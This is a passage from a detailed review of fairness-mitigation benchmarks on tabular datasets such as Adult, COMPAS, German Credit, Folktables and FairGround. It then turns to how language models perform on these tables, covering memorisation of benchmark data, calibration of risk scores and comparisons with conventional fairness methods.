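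| Dataset, groups and error rate | Average single model | Ensemble | Ensemble of ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women, false negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, white and other defendants, false positives | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and other applicants, false negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Individual models often had large gaps between groups, but these went in different directions and mostly cancelled out on average. On German Credit, the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. All but two tasks, one of which was Adult, were close to fair before anyone applied a mitigation method. A researcher who trains only a handful of models could therefore find a large gap by chance and credit a mitigation method with removing it.

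Adult has a persistent gap in error rates that most other benchmarks lack, so a mitigation method that helps on Adult may have little to correct elsewhere. This supports the claim that the size of the benefit changes between datasets, but only indirectly, because the experiment compared ordinary models and ensembles, not mitigation methods.

The finding is limited to error rates, and averaging cannot remove a difference in selection rates that comes from different base rates. The figures also leave out everyone for whom the ensembles made no prediction. With random forests on COMPAS, that would be almost half of the defendants, and a court would still have to decide about them.

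The result for COMPAS also depends on how researchers group the defendants. Narla compared several racial groups and, even after leaving out the smallest ones, found an equalized odds difference (the larger of two error gaps) of about 0.30 with gradient boosted trees. Cooper and colleagues instead merged everyone who was not white, and the previous section's example showed that merging can hide a gap.

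### A simple method on census data

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* gives the best evidence that one approach can consistently outperform others across many tasks. In this 2023 paper, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt asked whether newer methods improve on post-processing that sets a separate cutoff score for each group.

They found two ways that earlier comparisons had put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers usually required post-processing to remove the gap entirely but let competing methods keep a small one. If a new method is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.05, and post-processing is 77% accurate with no gap, the new method may have gained its extra point only because its fairness target was easier. Researchers also applied the methods to different underlying models, so a better model could make its fairness method look better.

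To deal with the difference in gaps, Cruz and Hardt extended post-processing so that users can choose how large a gap to allow. To compare the underlying models, they reversed the process ("unprocessing"), taking a model that a fairness method had produced and choosing new cutoffs for each group purely to maximise accuracy. This shows how well the model's scores predict the outcome when the cutoffs don't have to limit the gap.

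The experiment combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, two of them pre-processing and three in-processing. Some combinations don't work, so this gave 20 algorithms, including the ordinary models on their own. The researchers trained 50 versions of each algorithm, with different settings, for each of 11 tests. That made 1,000 models per test and 11,000 in total. Ten of the tests used the five Folktables tasks, first with the four largest racial groups and then with only white and Black people. The other test used MEPS, the survey of medical care.

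For each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate, and post-processed that one model to every level of fairness. In all 11 tests, this model matched or beat the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result also held for MEPS, which does not come from the census survey.

On three of the five Folktables tasks, one of the other fairness methods produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt point out that the method must have produced better scores, and suggest that extra computation may be one reason. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. Pre-processing methods generally offered poor trade-offs, and learning fair representations (LFR) reached low gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy.

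The same approach ranked first in every test, so rankings do not always change with the data. This is probably because large datasets leave less room for chance and gradient boosted trees predict these outcomes about as well as possible. The size of the disparity between groups still varied. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalized odds difference of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two.

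Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of their known errors, and used the income task instead of Adult. They therefore did not check whether earlier rankings on the three datasets were right, but their results suggest that a small reported lead over post-processing deserves suspicion unless the paper compared both methods with the same underlying model and the same allowed gap in error rates between groups. All their data came from US surveys, they measured only equalized odds, and they could test only methods with usable public code.

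### FairGround's 5,440 models

The widest comparison covers many more kinds of data. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods, plus a logistic regression without any, on the FairGround collection in 2025. Its 44 datasets give 136 combinations of a dataset and a protected attribute. Some combinations merge two attributes, such as sex and race. With five random splits for each, the number of models was:

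$$136 \times (7 + 1) \times 5 = 5{,}440$$

The methods included two for pre-processing, four for in-processing and one for post-processing. For each model, the researchers calculated how much the method changed two measures of performance and two of fairness compared with the logistic regression.

No method was consistently best. LFR, adversarial debiasing and an in-processing method called grid search tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between datasets and splits. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often lost a lot of accuracy. Many interventions changed a score by 0.01 or less, while others made a substantial difference, usually improving fairness but reducing accuracy.

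FairGround therefore supports the claims that the size of the benefit and the ranking of methods change from one dataset to another, though its evidence on rankings is less certain. If several methods barely change the result, chance decides which of them ranks first, and with only five splits per combination, it is hard to separate this instability from a real difference between datasets. Data preparation alone can also reorder the ranking, as the previous section described.

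To find out why the benefit varied, the researchers trained random forests to predict a method's effect from characteristics of the data. For the equalized odds difference, how accurately the other columns predict the protected attribute was influential for every method. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. Success on Adult is therefore better evidence about datasets that resemble it in these respects than about tabular data in general.

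#### Methods that never win on the usual three

Simson and colleagues also checked which of the seven methods ever ranked first on a fairness measure. Three methods never did on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but each did on at least one dataset in the wider collection. These methods were Disparate Impact Remover, which is a pre-processing method; GerryFair, an in-processing method that protects many overlapping subgroups; and the post-processing method. Researchers who relied on those three datasets would have had no reason to choose any of them.

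This is suggestive, but a method has fewer chances to come first on three datasets than on 44. If seven equally good methods were compared 15 times, once on each of five splits per dataset, any given method would have about a 10% chance of never coming first. The comparison also ranks methods by fairness alone. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap between groups, so a useless method can come first.

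It is also unclear which post-processing method the researchers tested. The paper's text lists group-specific thresholds, the method from Hardt and colleagues that performed best in the Folktables tests. The table of winners instead lists calibrated equalized odds, a separate method in the AIF360 toolkit. If the table is right, the results don't show how group-specific thresholds perform on FairGround. If the text is right, the weaker results may be related to the underlying model, since FairGround used logistic regression, which did poorly in the Folktables tests.

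#### How many datasets there really are

Many of the 44 entries are versions of the same data, such as the ten from Folktables and the four of German Credit. Counting all versions of the same data as one leaves 22 datasets, three of them artificial. The 136 combinations therefore provide far fewer than 136 independent results, and datasets with many versions have more weight in any overall ranking.

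### Choosing tests that disagree

Running every method on 136 combinations takes a lot of computing time, so Simson and colleagues looked for a smaller set of tests across which methods behave as differently as possible. Two tests with opposite results show more about when a method works than two with similar results, which are partly redundant.

For every pair of combinations, they calculated the rank correlation between the changes the methods produced. The selection starts with the combination that has the lowest average correlation with all the others. Each step adds the combination with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, then removes all other combinations from the same dataset. The procedure is "greedy" because it takes the best option at each step and never changes an earlier choice. It stops after a fixed number of combinations or when every remaining one has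 an average correlation of zero or more.

Suppose there are four tests. A's correlations with B, C and D are −0.6, 0.5 and −0.5. B's correlations with C and D are 0.1 and 0.4, and C and D have a correlation of −0.2. A has the lowest average, −0.2, so it comes first. B comes next, because it has the lowest correlation with A. The remaining candidates now have these averages:

$$\text{C}: \frac{0.5+0.1}{2} = 0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{D}: \frac{-0.5+0.4}{2} = -0.05$$

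The procedure adds D because its results differ so strongly from A's, even though they are similar to B's. C's average with A, B and D is about 0.13, so the selection ends with those three tests.

On FairGround this produced 22 tests, starting with the public health insurance task from Folktables, a heart disease dataset and US mortgage applications. Adult is not among them because its results were too similar to those of the tests already chosen, which does not prove that it is a bad test. A researcher who wants variety could therefore leave out Adult, the most popular dataset in the field.

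COMPAS and German Credit, however, appear three times each, because the procedure treats versions as separate datasets. If all Folktables tasks count as one source, the 22 tests come from only 12 sources. They include both the full and the smaller version of the health insurance task, each with race as the protected attribute. These two should give similar results, so the selection of both may be a sign that chance affected the correlations. It isn't proof, because low correlations with other chosen tests can offset a high correlation with one.

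The researchers also put together a set of five openly licensed datasets. On these, each of the seven methods came first on at least one fairness measure, which is more variety than the usual three datasets provide. But they chose the five using results from the same seven methods, so some of this variety comes from the selection itself. A stronger check would be to choose datasets using one group of methods and see whether they also separate methods not used in the selection.

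### One method on eight evaluations

Comparing many methods can obscure how much a single method's effect varies. In September 2026, Narla published tests of just one method, Fairlearn's version of group-specific thresholds, in eight evaluations using data from seven sources. Of the three old datasets, Narla used only COMPAS. Narla applied the method to logistic regression and gradient boosted trees in every evaluation, and to random forests in five, which gave 21 results.

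Post-processing for demographic parity narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. The table gives the demographic parity difference before and after post-processing for five of the data sources.

| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 0.329 → 0.011 | not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
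| Folktables income, all racial groups | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Folktables income, larger groups only | 0.301 → 0.114 | 0.276 → 0.177 | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| COMPAS, all racial groups | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| COMPAS, larger groups only | 0.385 → 0.187 | 0.202 → 0.163 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.018 → 0.019 | not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
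| Farm loans | 0.005 → 0.016 | not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

Most of the apparent failures at high gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American, too few for a reliable selection rate. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, the method narrowed the gap for all three models on both COMPAS and Folktables, bringing the total to 13 of 14 cases.

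The last failure was with a random forest on Student Performance, where the gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had chosen the cutoffs using the same pupils the model had trained on. A random forest can memorise its training data, and this one was 100% accurate on it, so its scores for those pupils were a poor guide to its scores for new ones. When Narla chose the cutoffs using pupils the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.007.

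The size of the benefit, by contrast, depended on the data. The gap fell by more than 90% on Law School, by 36% to 74% on the larger Folktables groups, and by 19% to 51% on the larger COMPAS groups. Someone who had tested the method only on COMPAS would have expected a much smaller benefit. The number of groups may explain part of the difference, because Narla's Law School data has only two and the other two datasets have more.

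The loss of accuracy also varied, even on the same data. In a second evaluation on Law School, the method reduced the gap by 96% to 97% for all three models. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for logistic regression and 16 for gradient boosted trees, but by only one point for the random forest. Some of that loss may be unrelated to fairness, because the method, unlike the original models, chose its cutoffs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on positive and on negative outcomes.

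The method increased the gap in three of the four cases where it was already small, but this is weaker evidence of harm than that count suggests. One increase, on Lending Club, was only 0.001. The other two were on the farm loans, where the protected attribute was the type of business, not a personal characteristic. Even there, the final gap was at most 0.031, well below the 0.1 that researchers often treat as acceptable.

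A smaller gap did not always mean better treatment, either. On Lending Club, gradient boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Post-processing made the rates nearly equal by raising them from less than 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, though only about 20% of the borrowers actually defaulted.

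## Language models tested on the same tables, 2023 to 2026

Conventional fairness methods need a model trained on the dataset's own rows. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it can make predictions about the people in Adult or COMPAS without that training. Since 2023, researchers have tested how fair these predictions are, mostly on the same familiar datasets.

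### From a table row to a prediction

A language model takes text and predicts what comes next, so researchers first have to rewrite each row as text, known as a prompt. For a person like those in Adult, it might read:

> Age: 42. Education: bachelor's degree. Occupation: sales. Hours per week: 45. Marital status: married. Sex: female. Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? A: yes. B: no.

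The simplest way to get a prediction is to record the reply "A" as 1 and "B" as 0, which is enough to calculate each group's selection and error rates. For a risk score, researchers use the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

If a model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so researchers may swap the order of the two answers, ask again and average the scores.

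A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. In few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, the prompt includes some rows with their correct answers. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the dataset.

Testing a language model on these tables also requires choosing how to word each row. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, begins each Adult row with "A person in 1996", although the survey took place in 1994. It also lists the Census Bureau's survey weight among the person's attributes.

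### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Fairness of ChatGPT* (2023) used COMPAS to test whether ChatGPT treated different groups alike and similar individuals alike. *DecodingTrust* used 200 rows of Adult, chosen so that men and women had the same base rate. The zero-shot demographic parity difference between men and women was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. With 100 people of each sex, the margin of error on each difference would be up to about 0.14, so these results are little evidence that GPT-4 was less fair. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

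The examples in the prompt had a clearer effect. GPT-4's gap was 0.10 when equal shares of the men and women in the 32 examples had high incomes, and 0.28 when all of the men and none of the women did.

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They also removed the protected attribute from the prompt to see how much the model relied on it.

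| | Attribute in the prompt | Attribute removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women: gap in selection rates | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Adult, men and women: gap in true positive rates | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS, Black and other defendants: gap in selection rates | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| COMPAS, Black and other defendants: gap in true positive rates | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The gaps were larger than those of a random forest or a small neural network trained on the same data. Fine-tuning or adding examples reduced them only moderately. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 had absorbed social stereotypes from its training text. The drop after they removed sex or race supports this, because the prompt contained none of the dataset's outcomes.

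On German Credit, GPT-3.5 classified almost everyone as a good risk, so both gaps were close to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that the features were too vague. The old code table may also have contributed, because a language model depends on the descriptions as well as the codes. The table's descriptions for savings and housing were wrong, and both columns were in the prompt. If the researchers relied on that table, as their use of sex suggests, they gave GPT-3.5 false information about the borrowers' savings and housing.

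A recurring problem is that models give the same answer for everyone. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), small language models predicted the same outcome for every COMPAS defendant. The paper rightly treats the resulting fairness scores as uninformative.

### Tables in the training text

Adult has been online since 1996, and copies appear in many tutorials. A language model's training data may therefore include the test rows and their answers, which researchers call contamination.

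Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for whether a model can reproduce a table word for word:

- The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one highly distinctive value in a random row and asks for it.
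- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of Adult exactly, but showed no sign of having memorised rows from elsewhere in the file, probably because the opening rows often appear in published programming notebooks. On Titanic, a popular table of the ship's passengers, both models could also reproduce random rows. Neither showed any sign of having memorised ACSIncome, the Folktables income task, which the researchers had built from the 2022 survey. The researchers did not test COMPAS or German Credit.

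A model that fails the test may still have seen the data, since it may have memorised rows that the prompt did not lead it to reproduce. Bordt and colleagues therefore also changed the data in ways that should hardly affect predictions that don't rely on memorisation. They altered a few digits, then renamed columns and categories, and finally replaced all names and values with anonymous numbers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt.

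| Format | Titanic | Adult | ACSIncome, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 81% | 78% |
| A few digits changed | 82% | 81% | 78% |
| Columns and categories renamed | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| Anonymous numbers | 65% | 63% | 57% |

Changing a few digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic by 14 points, so the model had evidently been recalling passengers instead of predicting whether they survived. The same change did not lower its accuracy on Adult. Replacing the values with anonymous numbers lowered accuracy sharply even on ACSIncome, which suggests that the model relies on general knowledge about jobs and education. Memorised rows therefore seem to have inflated GPT-4's accuracy on Adult very little.

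#### What recall does to a fairness score

Where a model does recall rows, its fairness score changes as well as its accuracy. Suppose it recalls the correct answer for a share *m* of the people in every group and predicts the rest as usual. A true positive rate of TPR then becomes *m* + (1 − *m*) × TPR, and a false positive rate shrinks to (1 − *m*) × FPR. Both gaps shrink in the same proportion:

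$$\text{measured equalized odds difference} = (1-m) \times \text{difference without recall}$$

If a model's true positive rates for two groups are 70% and 50% without memorized answers, and it recalls 40% of the answers in each group, the rates become 82% and 70%. The gap falls from 20 points to 12, although the model would treat new people no more fairly. The demographic parity difference moves towards the difference in base rates, which can raise or lower it. If the model recalls one group's rows more often than another's, the equalized odds difference can grow rather than shrink.

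#### Weaker forms of contamination

A model can also benefit from a dataset without being able to recite it. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions, which require less precise memory. One kind hides some values in a row and offers five possible replacements. The other shows five rows, only one of which is real. The researchers tested seven models on eight public datasets, including Adult and the Taiwanese cardholders, and found clear evidence of contamination in four. They also ran the tests by Bordt and colleagues on Adult with six of those models, all from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta or OpenAI, and none reproduced any row or value.

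The new test has a low threshold, because Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing. General knowledge can be enough, since a model that has never seen Adult can still infer that a person listed as a husband is probably male. Altered versions of each dataset and stronger statistical baselines help separate such knowledge from exposure to the data.

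In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) studied Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on about four million tables. Its developers had released the tables along with the model, so Gorla and Puduppully could search the training data directly. The model was 99.6% accurate on a dataset about American women's employment, which turned out to be in the training data. Across 64 datasets with a yes-or-no target, it beat always predicting the more common outcome by a median of only 2.5 percentage points.

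Gorla and Puduppully checked five recent papers on such models, and none reported this simple rule for comparison. The omission matters on Adult, where the rule is right 76% of the time. In a study by Bordt and colleagues, GPT-4 reached 81% on Adult, only five points better than the rule, while a logistic regression reached 86%.

### Census answers as a test of risk scores

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a software package that turns the five Folktables tasks into prompts. Each prompt states that the person took part in a 2018 survey of US residents, lists their features in short sentences and ends with a question adapted from the census questionnaire. The feature descriptions come from the Census Bureau's codebook, so researchers do not have to write their own. Users can also build new tasks from 28 features.

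The package mainly tests calibration. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 really have the positive outcome. To measure the error, Cruz and colleagues sort people into ten bins by score and compare the sum of the scores in each bin with the number of positive outcomes:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{bins}} \left|\,\text{positive outcomes} - \text{sum of scores}\,\right|$$

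Suppose 60 people have a score of 0.9 and 42 of them earn more than $50,000, while 40 people have a score of 0.2 and 12 of them do. The scores add up to 54 and 8, which differ from the actual counts by 12 and 4, so the error is (12 + 4)/100 = 0.16.

They tested 17 language models on 160,000 people from ACSIncome, without examples or fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and gradient boosted trees on 1.5 million others. Ranking ability in the table below is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a high income gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. The language models shown were trained to follow instructions.

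| | Ranking ability | Accuracy | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 74% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 | 76% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 69% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 74% | 0.03 | – |
| Gradient boosted trees | 0.90 | 82% | 0.00 | – |

The language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but their scores were poor estimates of probability. Models trained to follow instructions were generally overconfident, with many scores near 0 or 1. Asking them for a numerical probability instead of a letter usually improved their calibration but made their rankings slightly worse.

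Miscalibration can also differ between groups. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same chance of a high income. If an institution used a single cutoff, Black people would need a higher chance of a high income to reach it. Most of the models showed no difference this large, and some were biased in the opposite direction. Two small Gemma models predicted a high income for everyone, which gives a demographic parity difference of zero at an accuracy of 37%.

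All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful. The Census Bureau repeats the survey every year, so researchers can test a model on answers published after its training ended, which they cannot do with Adult. However, the package needs the probabilities of possible next words, which some companies do not provide.

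### Language models against conventional methods

Most papers on making language models fairer had compared one prompt with another. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, from April 2026, compared eight prompting methods with eight conventional mitigation methods. The researchers used Adult, COMPAS and the data on 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders, which they call "Credit" but which is unrelated to German Credit. They tested two protected attributes per dataset and repeated each test on three random splits.

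The prompting methods used GPT-4o mini and mostly differed in which 16 examples they put in the prompt. Some balanced the examples between groups, and one reversed some of the labels. The researchers applied the conventional methods to four ordinary types of model. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates.

| Dataset and attribute | Conventional methods | Prompting methods |
|---|---|---|
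| Adult, sex | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Adult, race | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Taiwanese cardholders, sex | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Taiwanese cardholders, age | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The conventional methods had 60% smaller gaps in true positive rates overall, 48% smaller gaps in selection rates and 11% higher accuracy. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance.

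However, almost three-quarters of the total difference in true positive gaps comes from race in COMPAS, a flawed dataset. Without that attribute, conventional methods still do better, but their advantage falls from 60% to 35%.

#### Newer models and fine-tuning

The researchers repeated the test on Adult with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Their average gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the four language models. This is the most recent direct comparison of its kind. There is very little evidence about the stronger models that companies have released since, and their gaps may not be the same size.

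Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini and a smaller Qwen model on the full training data worked much better than prompting, but it did not significantly improve fairness over the conventional methods. It took about an hour of training and cost about $8 per task and method. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 87% accuracy on Adult, compared with 85% for the study's conventional models, which did not include gradient boosted trees. Those also reached 87% on Adult in the tests by Bordt and colleagues.

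The study could not rule out contamination. It argues that contamination would more likely have helped the language models than hurt them, which makes the finding that they performed worse more convincing. This argument does not apply when comparing two language models, because one may have memorized more of the data than the other.

#### Why earlier results looked better

Several earlier papers had reported good results with prompting. The researchers attribute these results partly to balanced test sets, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. The gap in selection rates was 138% larger on 512 randomly chosen Adult rows than on 512 balanced ones.

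Part of that increase comes from base rates, which differ by about 19 percentage points between men and women in random rows but are equal in balanced ones.

The evidence on true positive rates is weaker. The average gap barely changed for sex, from 0.09 to 0.08, but doubled for race, from 0.08 to 0.16. A random sample of 512 rows contains only about a dozen high-income people who are not white, so one prediction can move their true positive rate by eight percentage points. Much of the increase for race could be due to chance. Testing on all the available rows would be better than using either kind of small sample.

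### New models, mostly old data

Most fairness research on language models still uses the old public tables, even though researchers have a new reason to abandon them, which is that the models may have been trained on them. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) rewrites Adult rows as short narratives. *Talking Trees* (2025), in which a language model builds a decision tree, acknowledges Adult's known limitations but considers it sufficient for a simple test.

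Researchers also still prepare the data in some of the old ways. *SMITE* (2025), which selects examples for the prompt, uses Adult and COMPAS with sex as the main protected attribute. Its COMPAS data has 5,278 rows, exactly the number of Black and white defendants left after ProPublica's usual filters. The *SMITE* researchers therefore appear to have removed every other racial group, even though they were mainly comparing men with women.

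Folktexts is not the only exception. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adapts post-processing to closed language models and tests it on both Adult and ACSIncome, using five racial categories for ACSIncome. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, went further and worked with a nonprofit on predicting housing placements. Their data combines table columns with notes by street outreach workers. A fine-tuned model that also used summaries of the notes was more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups. The task suits a language model far better than Adult does, because the notes contain information that a conventional model cannot easily use.

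At least one paper on tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables instead of from text, has moved further from the old datasets. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports results on 120 tasks, which combine the five Folktables targets with three protected attributes and eight states, but all the tasks come from a single American survey.

These individual papers cannot show what share of researchers changed their data, but they do show that alternatives were available. Simson and colleagues had released FairGround's 44 datasets six months before *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* appeared. That paper used three old datasets because they were widely studied, which also makes them likely to be in a language model's training text.
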